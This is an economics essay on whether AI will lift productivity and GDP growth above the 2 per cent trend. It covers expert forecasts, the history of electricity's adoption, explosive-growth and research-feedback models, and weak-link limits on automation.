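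Frey cites a field study in which an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer support staff by about 14 per cent, with much larger gains for novices. Support questions are fairly standard, so the answers are easy to judge. In a randomised trial by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, experienced programmers working on their own projects took about 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. The trial used AI tools from early 2025, which are far weaker than current ones, so the slowdown is poor evidence about the effect of today's tools.

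Frey's argument does not depend on that result, because someone must still take responsibility even when models improve. He adds that mistakes do more damage when AI can move money or delete a database without waiting for approval. But senior lawyers already read their juniors' drafts, and programmers already review one another's code, so only the additional checking reduces the gain. Where a computer can test the result, as in much of programming, that addition may be small. Frey accepts that the benefit depends on the task. His argument is a good reason to expect smaller savings in law, medicine and finance than in the trials, but it does not provide an estimate for the whole economy.

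Frey thinks the United States would be fortunate if AI matched even the short computer boom. He made a similar case in a November 2026 interview with MoneyWeek, which Partridge (2026), in *Carl Benedikt Frey*, summarises as the view that new technology does not necessarily boost productivity. Christopher Pissarides, a Nobel laureate at the London School of Economics, also doubts that AI will bring back fast productivity growth in Western economies, according to TechNews' *諾貝爾獎經濟學家潑冷水：AI 難重現 1980 年代繁榮，高生產力時代恐已結束* (2026). Robert Gordon's older argument that recent inventions are too small to replace the great ones of the past would imply a similar forecast.

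Labour productivity grew by nearly 3 per cent a year during the computer boom. AI could raise it much more slowly than that and still keep income per person growing at 2 per cent a year.

### The optimists' case

Aghion and Bunel also made a forecast that skips the inputs and assumes AI will raise growth as much as earlier general-purpose technologies did. European labour productivity grew by 1.8 per cent a year from 1899 to 1913 and by 3.1 per cent from 1921 to 1932, as electricity spread. American labour productivity grew by 1.4 per cent a year from 1984 to 1995 and by 2.2 per cent from 1996 to 2007, as computers and the internet spread. Growth should therefore rise by 1.3 percentage points if AI resembles electricity, and by 0.8 points if it resembles computers.

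This method credits the technology with the whole rise in growth, although Europe in the 1920s was also recovering from a war. It also measures the change in growth rather than the technology's total contribution, which the opening example used. In the growth accounts, information technology's contribution roughly doubled after 1995, to 1.5 points a year. Growth rose by about as much as that contribution increased, which was about half of the 1.5 points. Similarly, AI could contribute a full point without raising growth if the contribution of older technologies fell by a point.

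Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI, is optimistic about the technology, but said in October 2025 that he expects it to blend into the existing growth of about 2 per cent a year. Computers and smartphones also changed daily life without visibly bending the long-run GDP curve, because they spread gradually through the economy. Jones describes the same pattern.

Syverson comes to a similar range from the American record. In his August 2026 paper for the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, he writes that past general-purpose technologies raised annual productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 points for a decade or two. That would raise productivity by a total of between 10 per cent (1 point over ten years) and 35 per cent (1.5 points over twenty). Syverson considers a similar rise from AI plausible but does not predict it. He notes that nobody has ever observed the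 rise of 5 to 10 points that some enthusiasts expect.

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who once chaired the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, told a Chinese business newspaper that labour productivity growth could rise from 1.5 per cent to about 2.5 per cent (冯, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*). He thinks that most firms have yet to use AI on a large scale. Even if the models stopped improving today, he argues, productivity would keep rising as firms learned to use the models' existing abilities.

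Adding a percentage point to productivity growth might only keep Jones's line straight, rather than cause a structural break, because an ageing population works fewer hours per person. If hours per person fall by 0.3 per cent a year, productivity growth of 2.5 per cent gives income growth of 2.2 per cent per person. Without the extra point, productivity would grow by 1.5 per cent and income per person by only 1.2 per cent.

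Other institutional forecasts are similar. SUERF's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies* reports a study that applied Acemoglu's framework to separate sectors and to slow, medium and fast adoption. It found an extra 0.4 to 1.3 points of labour productivity growth a year for the United States and Britain. The gain is smaller where finance and other knowledge-intensive services make up less of the economy, so Italy and Japan get only 0.2 to 0.8 points. In February 2026 the US Congressional Budget Office accounted for AI in its productivity forecast for the first time. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* warns that the government is now counting on gains that may not arrive.

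Moll and Imas (2026) expect much faster growth in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*. They believe that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a reasonable baseline. The United States would then grow faster than it did with any previous general-purpose technology. Whether that would count as a structural break depends on what happened after those 15 years.

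### What a survey of economists found

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey on how AI would affect the American economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the institute paid the experts by the hour.

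Participants forecast how they expected the economy to develop, then how it would develop under three scenarios for AI capability in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle nearly all those that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. On average, the economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39, 47 and 14 per cent.

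The table shows the median forecasts of annual growth in total GDP, in per cent.

| Group | Expected, 2025–29 | Expected, 2045–49 | Rapid scenario, 2025–29 | Rapid scenario, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| AI experts | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| General public | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

The economists' main forecast is for growth of a little over 2 per cent a year per person, after subtracting a few tenths of a point for population growth. That is almost exactly the existing trend. Their median forecasts for growth in total factor productivity were 1.2 per cent a year around 2030 and 1.5 per cent around 2050, compared with about 1 per cent now.

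The economists' forecast stays at 2.5 per cent, but it may include a growing contribution from AI. Most other forecasts of GDP growth for 2025 to 2029 are between 1.9 and 2.1 per cent, about half a point lower than theirs. For 2045 to 2049, the two other forecasts that Karger and colleagues found fall to 1.3 and 1.6 per cent, mostly because an ageing population should slow growth, and the gap widens to about a point. If AI explains the gap, the economists expect it to add roughly a point a year to growth by the late 2040s, which would only offset the slowdown from other causes.

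Even in the rapid scenario, where machines are better than people at most work, the median economist thought GDP growth would rise to only 3.5 per cent, below the average of 4.06 per cent during the postwar boom of 1951 to 1973. Population growth was much faster then, so GDP per person could still grow faster than it did in the boom. Individual economists were also very unsure. The median economist's range for 2045 to 2049 in this scenario ran from 1 to 7 per cent.

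Karger and colleagues found that people disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. So a forecaster who learns that AI has improved faster than expected may not change their growth forecast much.

The survey has weaknesses. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group of Nobel laureates and other well-known names that the institute had invited. The institute also showed participants past growth figures, which may have pulled their forecasts towards the trend. The slow scenario for 2030 looked too slow within a year, because by late 2026 AI agents often finished programming tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was that new technologies take decades to spread, and many cited electricity.

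### How long did factories take to reorganise?

The standard account of electricity in factories comes from the economic historian Paul David's 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*, which tried to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. In that account, which Aghion and Bunel retell, factories had driven their machines from one long rotating shaft since they ran on water power. They kept the shaft when they first bought electric dynamos, so the switch changed little about how people worked.

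In the 1910s, small motors finally let factories remove the shaft and rearrange their machines, which led to the assembly line. Productivity rose about thirty years after the technology became available. Electrifying homes took even longer. ITIF notes that Thomas Edison brought electricity to the first home in 1882, but that it did not reach 90 per cent of American homes until the late 1940s.

Aghion and Bunel apply the thirty-year delay to AI. They count from the 1990s, when machine learning became prominent, and conclude that the gains should arrive in the next few years. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, the gains would arrive in the early 2050s. The history of electricity is consistent with either date, so the length of the delay is less useful than the reason for it. The delay occurred because factories had to redesign the whole workplace around electricity before they got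 most of the benefit.

AI can skip some of that. Firms get it over the internet, on computers they already own, and do not have to rebuild anything to start. Three years after ChatGPT appeared, the 18 per cent of American firms that used AI employed 32 per cent of workers. According to ITIF, users told researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that generative AI saved them an average of 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week, or 5.5 per cent of their time. Acemoglu's inputs imply a saving of about 1.2 per cent of all labour costs after ten years. If these reports are accurate, AI would reach that figure once fewer than a quarter of workers saved as much time as these users. But workers may overestimate the time they save, or use it for something other than extra output.

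First use of AI is spreading much faster than first use of electricity did. The evidence on reorganisation is weaker. Furman divides firms into three groups. Some are less productive for now because they employ people to experiment with AI and have gained little from it. Most have not used it on a large scale. Perhaps 10 per cent have worked out how to use it and are getting large gains. This resembles the period when factories had bought dynamos but kept their shafts, except that perhaps a tenth of firms have already passed that stage after only a few years.

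Korinek and colleagues' scenarios imply very fast adoption by historical standards. In their model, the share of affected work that AI does follows an S-curve from 10 per cent in mid-2026 towards 100 per cent. If the curves are extended past 2030, AI takes about 19 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent in the modest scenario and 9 years in the substantial one. In Carlaw and Lipsey's simulations, a technology takes about 62 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its full improvement. Even the modest scenario therefore assumes that firms will reorganise for AI much faster than they did for electricity.

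Faster adoption concentrates a technology's gains in fewer years without making the total larger. A technology that eventually makes people 40 per cent richer adds at most 0.7 percentage points to annual growth if it takes 50 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its effect, but 1.9 points at its peak if it takes 19 years. If growth would otherwise be 1 per cent, the faster adoption would raise it to nearly 3 per cent, and it would then fall back as the gains ran out. An AI of ordinary importance could thus produce a boom like that of 1995 to 2004, but the next technology would have to arrive sooner to keep average growth at 2 per cent.

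## Why might AI raise the growth rate when earlier technologies did not?

The simplest forecast is that AI will leave the 2 per cent trend in American income per person unchanged, as electricity, cars and computers did. This is a reference-class argument, in which we predict that AI will do what similar technologies usually did. Nine of the general-purpose technologies on the long list date from roughly 1870 onward, and none of them clearly raised the trend. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to turn such a record into a probability, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real cases. That gives the next technology a 1 in 11 chance (9 per cent) of raising the trend.

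Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, accept this argument for technologies in general. They don't expect cheap nuclear fusion, for example, to cause explosive growth, though it would be valuable. They treat the record as a prior, a starting probability that strong enough evidence about the particular technology can outweigh. To get from 1 in 11 to even odds, a forecaster needs evidence that is ten times as likely if AI will raise growth as if it won't.

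Erdil and Besiroglu think such evidence exists for AI that can do most or all of the work people do. An economy can use its output to build more machines, power stations and computers, but not more workers. Labour is also the largest input, earning about two-thirds of income. Earlier technologies made workers more productive or took over some of their tasks, but people still had to do the rest. If machines could replace workers in general, the economy could build more of its largest input too, and nearly every standard growth model then allows explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth this century about as likely as not if such AI arrives, and call any estimate below 20 per cent unreasonably low.

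Erdil and Besiroglu's evidence comes from models that agree partly because they share an assumption, that an economy can use its output to buy unlimited substitutes for workers. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent models would be. Erdil and Besiroglu also warn that they are applying the models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them. Their argument covers only AI that can do nearly everything. If AI leaves many essential tasks to people, the historical record remains a good guide. But growth need not be explosive to count as a structural break, since a lasting rise in the growth rate from 2 to 3 per cent would be enough.

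### If machines could do all the work

Accumulating machines can't sustain growth today, because machines need people to work with them. Let output be *Y* = *K*^(1/3) *L*^(2/3), where *K* is the number of machines and *L* the number of workers. With a fixed number of workers, doubling the machines multiplies output by 2^(1/3), a gain of only 26 per cent. Machines also wear out, so a country that invests a fixed share of its output eventually uses all of that investment to replace them.

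Trammell and Korinek consider what happens if machines can do everything workers do. Output is then *Y* = *AK* + *BL*, where *A* is output per machine and *B* is output per worker. The table compares two economies that both start with 100 machines, 100 workers and 100 units of output. In the second economy, *A* and *B* are both 0.5.

| Machines | Output if machines need workers | Output if machines can replace workers |
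|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 126 | 150 |
| 400 | 159 | 250 |
| 800 | 200 | 450 |
| 1,600 | 252 | 850 |

In the last column, each extra machine adds half a unit of output, however many machines there already are, so capital no longer has diminishing returns. As machines accumulate, the workers' contribution becomes negligible and growth approaches *sA* − *d*, where *s* is the share of output invested in machines and *d* is the share of machines that wears out each year. If *s* is 20 per cent, *A* is 0.5 and *d* is 5 per cent, output grows by 5 per cent a year indefinitely, without new ideas. If new ideas also keep raising *A*, the growth rate keeps rising.

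How fast output would grow depends on how much a machine worker costs. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that enough computing to match a human brain cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. In their model, an economy that invested 20 per cent of its output would then grow by 30 per cent a year. But estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain. If matching it takes ten times as much computing, the same formula gives only about 6 per cent a year, and wear and tear, which they leave out, could cancel all of that growth. The estimate also excludes robot bodies, and they put the cost of an industrial welding robot at around $100,000. But they expected computing prices to halve about every two and a half years, which would make up for a tenfold underestimate of the computing needed in about eight years.

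Land and natural resources could also limit growth, because nobody can build more of them. They earn less than 5 per cent of income today. In Trammell and Korinek's model, growth in output per person equals TFP growth divided by the income share of everything that investment cannot increase. When that share includes labour, it is 0.67, so TFP growth of 1 per cent a year raises output per person by 1 / 0.67, or 1.5 per cent a year. If the share includes only land and natural resources, at 5 per cent of income, growth is 1 / 0.05, or 20 per cent. Growth would slow if resources became scarce enough for their share to rise, though Trammell and Korinek think a hard limit is unlikely in the foreseeable future. Humanity uses energy at less than a five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface.

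### If machines could do the research

AI could also raise growth by producing ideas. Better ideas raise output, and a richer economy can pay for more AI systems to find new ideas. This would restore the feedback from output to ideas that ended when richer families began to have fewer children.

Whether the loop accelerates depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. In the semi-endogenous equation, growth is *R*^λ / *A*^(1−φ), where *R* is research effort and *A* is now the stock of ideas. The return to research, *r* = λ / (1 − φ), is the percentage by which the stock of ideas eventually rises if research effort permanently rises by 1 per cent. Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply an *r* of about one-third for the American economy.

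Suppose that AI does all research, people are still essential for producing goods, and output rises in proportion to the stock of ideas. If research effort doubles and *r* is one-third, the following happens:

1. The stock of ideas, and therefore output, eventually rises by 26 per cent.
2. The richer economy buys 26 per cent more research, which raises the stock of ideas by another 8 per cent.
3. That pays for 8 per cent more research, which adds less than 3 per cent.

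The rounds keep shrinking, and together they raise output by 41 per cent. The feedback increases the original gain but then dies out. If *r* were above one, each round would be larger than the last and growth would accelerate.

The feedback is stronger if machines can also replace people in production. Let α be the weight of capital in producing goods, the exponent of one-third in the earlier production function. A 1 per cent rise in the stock of ideas raises output, some of which is invested in more capital, and output eventually rises by 1 / (1 − α) per cent. Research effort rises by the same percentage, which raises the stock of ideas by *r* / (1 − α) per cent. The loop accelerates if this second rise in ideas is more than 1 per cent, which requires *r* + α to be above one. Trammell and Korinek take this condition from Aghion, Jones and Jones, whose 2019 chapter on AI and growth also covers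 research that is only partly automated.

| What machines can do | The loop accelerates if | If *r* is 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| All research, but goods depend on people | *r* is above 1 | It dies out |
| All research and part of production | *r* + α is above 1 | It accelerates only if α is above 2/3 |
| All research and all production | *r* is above 0 | It accelerates |

So the whole-economy estimate suggests that automating research alone would not lead to ever-faster growth, but the temporary effect could be very large. Trammell and Korinek calculate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain. That is about the number of human researchers in the world, and the computing power of these chips has been doubling every ten months. If *r* is one-third, a 20-fold rise in research effort would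 eventually multiply the stock of ideas by 2.7, even before any feedback. This would be a level effect, but as large as fifty years of growth at 2 per cent. The extra research effort could also help find ways to automate production, in which case the condition in the last row of the table would apply.

### How strong is the feedback?

An *r* of one-third may be too low for AI researchers. Ekerdt and Wu estimate an *r* of about three-fifths after allowing for the falling average ability of human researchers, a problem that does not arise if a company can run many copies of its best model. With capital's present weight of one-third, *r* + α would be 0.93, just below the threshold.

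Estimates for computing are much higher. Chip performance has grown about five times as fast as the research workforce behind it, which implies an *r* of about 5. A 2025 review by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson found that the computing needed for a given AI capability has roughly halved each year while the number of AI researchers has grown a little more slowly, so *r* for software is above one. These figures may overstate *r* because some of the gains may not have come from the researchers counted. Chipmakers benefit from advances in other industries, and AI researchers have had increasing computing power for their experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) identifies limits on computing and data that could slow software progress. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that adding researchers may help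 less if research cannot be split into parts that run at the same time.

A feedback loop that would fade if only one field improved can accelerate when several fields improve together. Suppose the number of virtual researchers is proportional to chip performance multiplied by software efficiency, and *r* is 0.6 in each field. If only software improves, doubling the number of researchers eventually increases that number by a further 52 per cent, and each later increase is smaller. If both fields improve, the further increase is 130 per cent, and each later increase is larger.

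*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one research sector helps the others. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are stronger than the diminishing returns to ideas. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors sends growth towards infinity within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this in the model if tasks are automated fast enough.

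The simulation starts with fully automated software research, so it does not predict whether or when that will happen. Economists also have not settled how strong the loops are. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists estimating the condition for acceleration, including economic feedback, as a task for future research. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself: 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. These odds are for faster AI progress, and the whole economy need not grow equally fast.

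Automating more research could even slow growth. Companies pay for research because a successful invention earns profits until a better one replaces it. If AI shortens that period too much, fewer companies will invest. Aghion and colleagues describe a model in which partly automating research lowers growth for this reason. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) models invention as the combination of existing ideas. In this model, AI makes ideas easier to combine, but researchers then choose ideas that are closer together, and beyond a certain level of automation this slows the growth of knowledge. Both results depend on how researchers and investors respond to AI, so they show that a slowdown is possible but don't predict one.

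### Why past automation did not raise growth

Neither kind of automation is new. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, and scientific instruments have taken over a lot of work researchers once did by hand. Aghion and colleagues suggest that the last 150 years of progress can be seen as a history of automation, and that AI may be the next phase rather than a sharp break. They therefore needed a model in which growth stays constant even as machines take over more and more work.

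In the simplest model of automation, published by Joseph Zeira in 1998, automating more tasks raises the growth rate. Growth in output per worker equals TFP growth divided by 1 − α, where α is the share of tasks that machines do. If TFP grows by 1 per cent a year and machines go from doing a third of tasks to doing half, growth rises from 1.5 to 2 per cent. Capital's share of income also rises from a third to a half. Jones points out that this is hard to reconcile with the twentieth century, when many tasks were automated but growth and capital's share stayed fairly stable.

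Aghion and colleagues lowered the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input or task can stand in for another, from 1 in Zeira's model to below 1. Every task is then essential, and having plenty of one task cannot make up for too little of another. In this case, automation helps mainly by letting people concentrate on the remaining tasks.

For example, suppose the elasticity is one-half and machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining human tasks every year. After 69 years, people do half as many tasks, and each task gets twice as much labour. Half as many tasks hold back output, and each holds it back half as much, so the same workforce contributes as much as one four times its size would have before. A fourfold gain in 69 years is 2 per cent a year. In general, the annual growth rate is θ / (1 − σ), where θ is the share of remaining tasks that machines take over each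 year and σ is the elasticity. As long as θ stays the same, automation can continue for centuries without changing the growth rate.

In this result, overall growth becomes constant only once machines already do nearly all tasks, and Jones is unsure whether the result describes the American economy today. Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu removed this limitation in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change* (2024) by letting machines improve as well. More automation raises capital's share of income, while better and cheaper machines lower it, because spending on them falls when tasks are hard to substitute. If the two changes happen at the same rate, capital's share stays constant and the economy can grow steadily while people still do many of the tasks. Computers illustrate the second effect, because they are now everywhere but their prices fell so quickly that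 income from information technology is still only about 2 to 3 per cent of GDP.

This balance can't last forever, because the share of tasks that machines do cannot exceed 100 per cent. If the share starts at 50 per cent and rises by 1 per cent of its level each year, it reaches 100 per cent in 70 years. The model therefore explains why past automation was compatible with steady growth, but it does not imply that growth would stay steady if AI automated all the remaining tasks.

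The same reasoning applies to research. If λ is 1 and φ is −1, output per person grows half as fast as effective research effort. When the number of researchers grows by 2 per cent a year and automation adds another 2 points, effective research effort grows by 4 per cent and output per person by 2 per cent. If automation had stopped, growth in output per person would eventually have fallen to 1 per cent, which matches Jones's claim that new technologies kept growth from slowing. If AI continues to automate research at the old pace, growth stays at 2 per cent. If AI doubles that pace, growth rises to 3 per cent for as long as the faster pace lasts.

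Some evidence suggests a faster pace. Automation used to affect mostly low-skilled work, but Eloundou and colleagues found that, of 11 job groups, scientists and researchers were the most exposed to language models. Exposure doesn't show that research has sped up, and measurements from AI companies are better evidence of that. Jones also considers the extreme case in which machines do all research. Growth could then explode, for example if φ is above zero, which is the same as *r* above one when λ is 1. How close the economy could get to that case depends on the weak links, the slow-to-improve tasks that still need people. Jones and Tonetti simulate this with a model of gradual automation in both goods and research.

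### Light bulbs, dynamos and microscopes

Baily and colleagues sort inventions into three types, each named after an example. The light bulb represents ordinary inventions, the dynamo represents general-purpose technologies, and the compound microscope represents inventions in the method of invention, which make research itself more productive. They expect this third type to have a longer-lasting effect on growth than the light bulb type because it makes later discoveries easier.

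Baily and colleagues concluded in 2025 that generative AI is both a "dynamo", a general-purpose technology, and a "microscope", a tool that improves research. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (2026), Baily, Byrne and colleagues keep that conclusion but call the evidence "suggestive". They describe how AI can help researchers restore flawed images of distant galaxies, fill gaps in data, analyse large collections of text and build "digital twins", computer models that stand in for physical systems in drug discovery or materials science. Scientists account for a much larger share of conversations with Claude than of jobs. Since 2023, about 60 listed companies a quarter have mentioned AI on their earnings calls in connection with research. These figures show that researchers use AI and that companies talk about it, but they don't measure how many more discoveries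 researchers make with it.

In semi-endogenous theory, a single research tool permanently enlarges the stock of ideas but raises growth only temporarily. Suppose a new tool doubles what every researcher can do and then stops improving. With λ at 1 and Bloom and colleagues' φ of about −2, growth jumps from 2 to 4 per cent, then falls to about 2.8 per cent after ten years and 2.3 per cent after 25. It eventually returns to 2 per cent, with the stock of ideas 26 per cent larger than it would have been without the tool. This may be why neither microscopes nor computers changed the trend. To raise growth permanently, AI would have to keep making researchers more productive at a faster rate than earlier tools did, or start a self-sustaining loop.

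Baily and colleagues also warn that the contribution of older information technology may be fading, so generative AI would have to match it just to keep productivity growth at its recent rate. Their warning is close to Jones's argument, although they expect AI to raise productivity noticeably.

Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, try to measure the effect using official American statistics. They separate the part of the economy that produces innovations from the part that uses them, so that AI can raise productivity in both. Labour productivity grew by 2 per cent a year from 2017 to 2024, 1.2 percentage points faster than from 2012 to 2017. The contribution of software products and software research rose from about 0.4 to 1 point a year, accounting for half of the growth from 2017 to 2024 and half of the acceleration.

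Bontadini and colleagues interpret this as a sign that AI is already affecting productivity. But the figures cover all software, and ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, so much of the gain probably came from other programs and older kinds of AI. The faster growth was also below the 2.3 per cent average that ITIF reports for 1947 to 2007. Software may have helped productivity growth recover, but we would also expect growth to return to its old rate if the earlier trend were continuing.

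## How far would the tasks that AI cannot do hold growth back?

In most models that predict explosive growth, machines eventually do every essential task. As long as people must do some of these tasks, those weak links keep total output finite, however much machines produce. Economists disagree about how low this limit is and how long it will last.

### From O-rings to automation

The economist Michael Kremer introduced the idea in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, a rubber seal used in the booster rockets of the space shuttle Challenger. In 1986 one of these seals failed in the cold, and the shuttle broke apart soon after launch because its other parts could not make up for the failure.

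In Kremer's model, making a product takes several tasks, and a worker's skill is the share of the product's value that survives that worker's task. Output is proportional to all the skills multiplied together. If ten workers each preserve 99 per cent of the value, the product keeps 90 per cent of it. If one of the ten preserves only half, the product keeps 46 per cent, and it would keep only 50 per cent even if the other nine workers were perfect.

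Jones applies the same reasoning to computers. He points out that a desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) asks whether anyone in 1970 would have expected growth to stay at 2 per cent if they had known how cheap computing would become.

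Jones also thinks weak links could make the dangers of AI arrive sooner, even while they delay its benefits. If breaking one link can stop the whole chain, someone who uses AI to hack the financial system can do enormous damage even if AI is good at nothing else.

### What unlimited output of some tasks would add

Economists who study automation usually describe weak links with the elasticity of substitution, σ, because the amount of work that machines do can grow without limit, whereas skill in Kremer's model cannot exceed 100 per cent. When σ is one-half, the arithmetic is the same as for a trip that takes half an hour by train and half an hour on foot. Even an infinitely fast train would leave the half-hour walk, so the traveller could make at most twice as many trips in a day.

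For other values of σ, let *X* be the output of the tasks that AI takes over and *N* the output of all the others. Total output *Y* follows

*Y*^(−*p*) = *aX*^(−*p*) + *bN*^(−*p*), where *p* = (1 − σ)/σ.

With σ below one, *p* is positive, so the term with *X* shrinks to zero as *X* grows. In a competitive market, the share of the right-hand side that comes from that term equals *s*, the share of output that buyers spend on those tasks. Making *X* unlimited therefore leaves (1 − *s*)*Y*^(−*p*) on the right, and solving for output gives

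new output / old output = (1 − *s*)^(−σ/(1 − σ)).

| Share of output that becomes unlimited | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| 33% | +19% | +50% | 3.4 times |
| 50% | +35% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply this formula to software, which makes up about 2 per cent of American GDP, and to cognitive work, which they put at a third. They find that unlimited software would raise GDP by about 2 per cent and unlimited cognitive work would raise it by 18 per cent. The formula gives the same figure for software but 19 per cent for cognitive work. The difference is probably due to rounding, since a share of 32.5 per cent, half of labour's average share in their data, gives 18 per cent.

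However, the two figures are not comparable, because the software figure uses an elasticity of 0.5 and the cognitive work figure uses 0.3. Unlimited cognitive work would raise GDP by 50 per cent at an elasticity of 0.5, while unlimited software would add less than 1 per cent at 0.3.

The formula also holds all other inputs fixed, so it understates the eventual gains. If AI did all cognitive work, accountants and programmers could take other jobs, and firms could build more machines. Suppose cognitive work, other human work and capital each earn a third of income, and displaced workers are as productive in the other work as the people already doing it. The gain from unlimited cognitive work is then as follows.

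| What else changes | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19% | 50% |
| Displaced workers move to the other human tasks | 48% | 100% |
| Capital also grows in proportion to output | 169% | 300% |

Even with an elasticity of 0.3, the full gain equals fifty years of growth at 2 per cent, so weak links of this strength would still let AI raise income greatly without doing any physical work. The gain would raise the level of income but not its long-run growth rate, and it would take time because programmers, for example, would need to retrain as electricians.

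### How much past growth came from automation?

Jones and Tonetti estimated how much automation contributed to American growth, then used the result to simulate the future. They have revised their numbers repeatedly, and they warn on the title page of version 0.4, dated 29 March 2026, that the numbers may change. The figures below come from that version unless another is named.

In their model, people or machines can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. A firm automates a task when the cost of the machine falls to the cost of the worker. At that moment the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, if the machine improves faster than the worker would have. If it improves 3.6 per cent a year faster, the task costs about half as much after 20 years as it would with people. TFP growth is then

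baseline growth + capital's share of income × machines' lead.

Baseline growth is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, plus everything else that raises TFP. The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve than people. Neither appears in official statistics, so Jones and Tonetti worked them out from other figures for American private business between 1950 and 2023, using an elasticity of 0.3:

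1. The productivity of labour, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, grew by 2.3 per cent a year.
2. Machines took over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, which let people concentrate on fewer tasks. This adds 1.7 / (1 − 0.3), or 2.4 per cent a year.
3. Subtracting 2.4 from 2.3 leaves baseline growth of −0.1 per cent a year.
4. TFP grew by 1.2 per cent a year and capital earned 35 per cent of income, so the machines' lead must have been about 3.6 percentage points a year.

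To do the calculation in the second step, Jones and Tonetti assume that the tasks firms automate take, on average, at least as much labour as the typical task that people still do. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines are often good at things people find hard, such as long calculations, and bad at things people do without thinking, such as walking. If firms had mostly automated tasks that needed little labour, baseline growth would have been higher and automation would have mattered less. Nobody has tested the assumption yet, although Jones and Tonetti think future research could.

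The figure of 1.7 per cent is even less certain. No government counts automated tasks, so Jones and Tonetti used Deep Research, an OpenAI system that finds and summarises sources, instead of hiring research assistants to search the literature. It first listed tasks that an industry needed both in 1950 and today and that people could do in principle. It then estimated, at roughly ten-year intervals, how far businesses had automated each task. By these estimates, machines did 33 per cent of private business tasks in 1950, 55 per cent in 1975, 72 per cent in 2000 and 81 per cent in 2023.

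Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic", and their results are very sensitive to it. When they halve the automation rate, baseline growth could be as high as 1.1 per cent a year, which is almost all of TFP growth, and the smallest lead for machines that fits the data drops to 0.1 points. Halving the rate means assuming that machines did 64 per cent of tasks in 2023 instead of 81 per cent. An AI system could easily be that far off when estimating something nobody has measured, and Jones and Tonetti have not yet repeated the exercise enough times to estimate a margin of error.

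### What if automation had stopped in 1950?

To estimate automation's contribution to growth, Jones and Tonetti imagined that firms could not automate any more tasks after 1950. Machines kept improving at their historical pace, but only at the one-third of tasks they already did. These tasks became so cheap that hardly any spending went to them, and capital's share of income fell close to zero by 2023, compared with an actual share of 42 per cent. The machines' faster improvement then added almost nothing to output, because the tasks still done by people held it back.

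Without further automation, private business would have lost at least 87 per cent of its TFP growth between 1950 and 2023. TFP would have risen by only about 12 per cent, rather than about 140 per cent (an average of 1.2 per cent a year).

The estimates for single industries are lower, at 57 per cent for motor vehicles, 50 per cent for retail and software, 28 per cent for agriculture and 20 per cent for computers. One reason is that, except for agriculture, these calculations do not stop automation until 1987, so lost growth has less time to build up.

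The result supports Jones's claim that growth would have slowed without new technologies, if new technologies were what allowed machines to take over more tasks. It doesn't show which technologies mattered. Jones and Tonetti also assume that machines would have improved just as fast even if firms could not have put them to new uses, but in that case inventors would probably have worked on something else.

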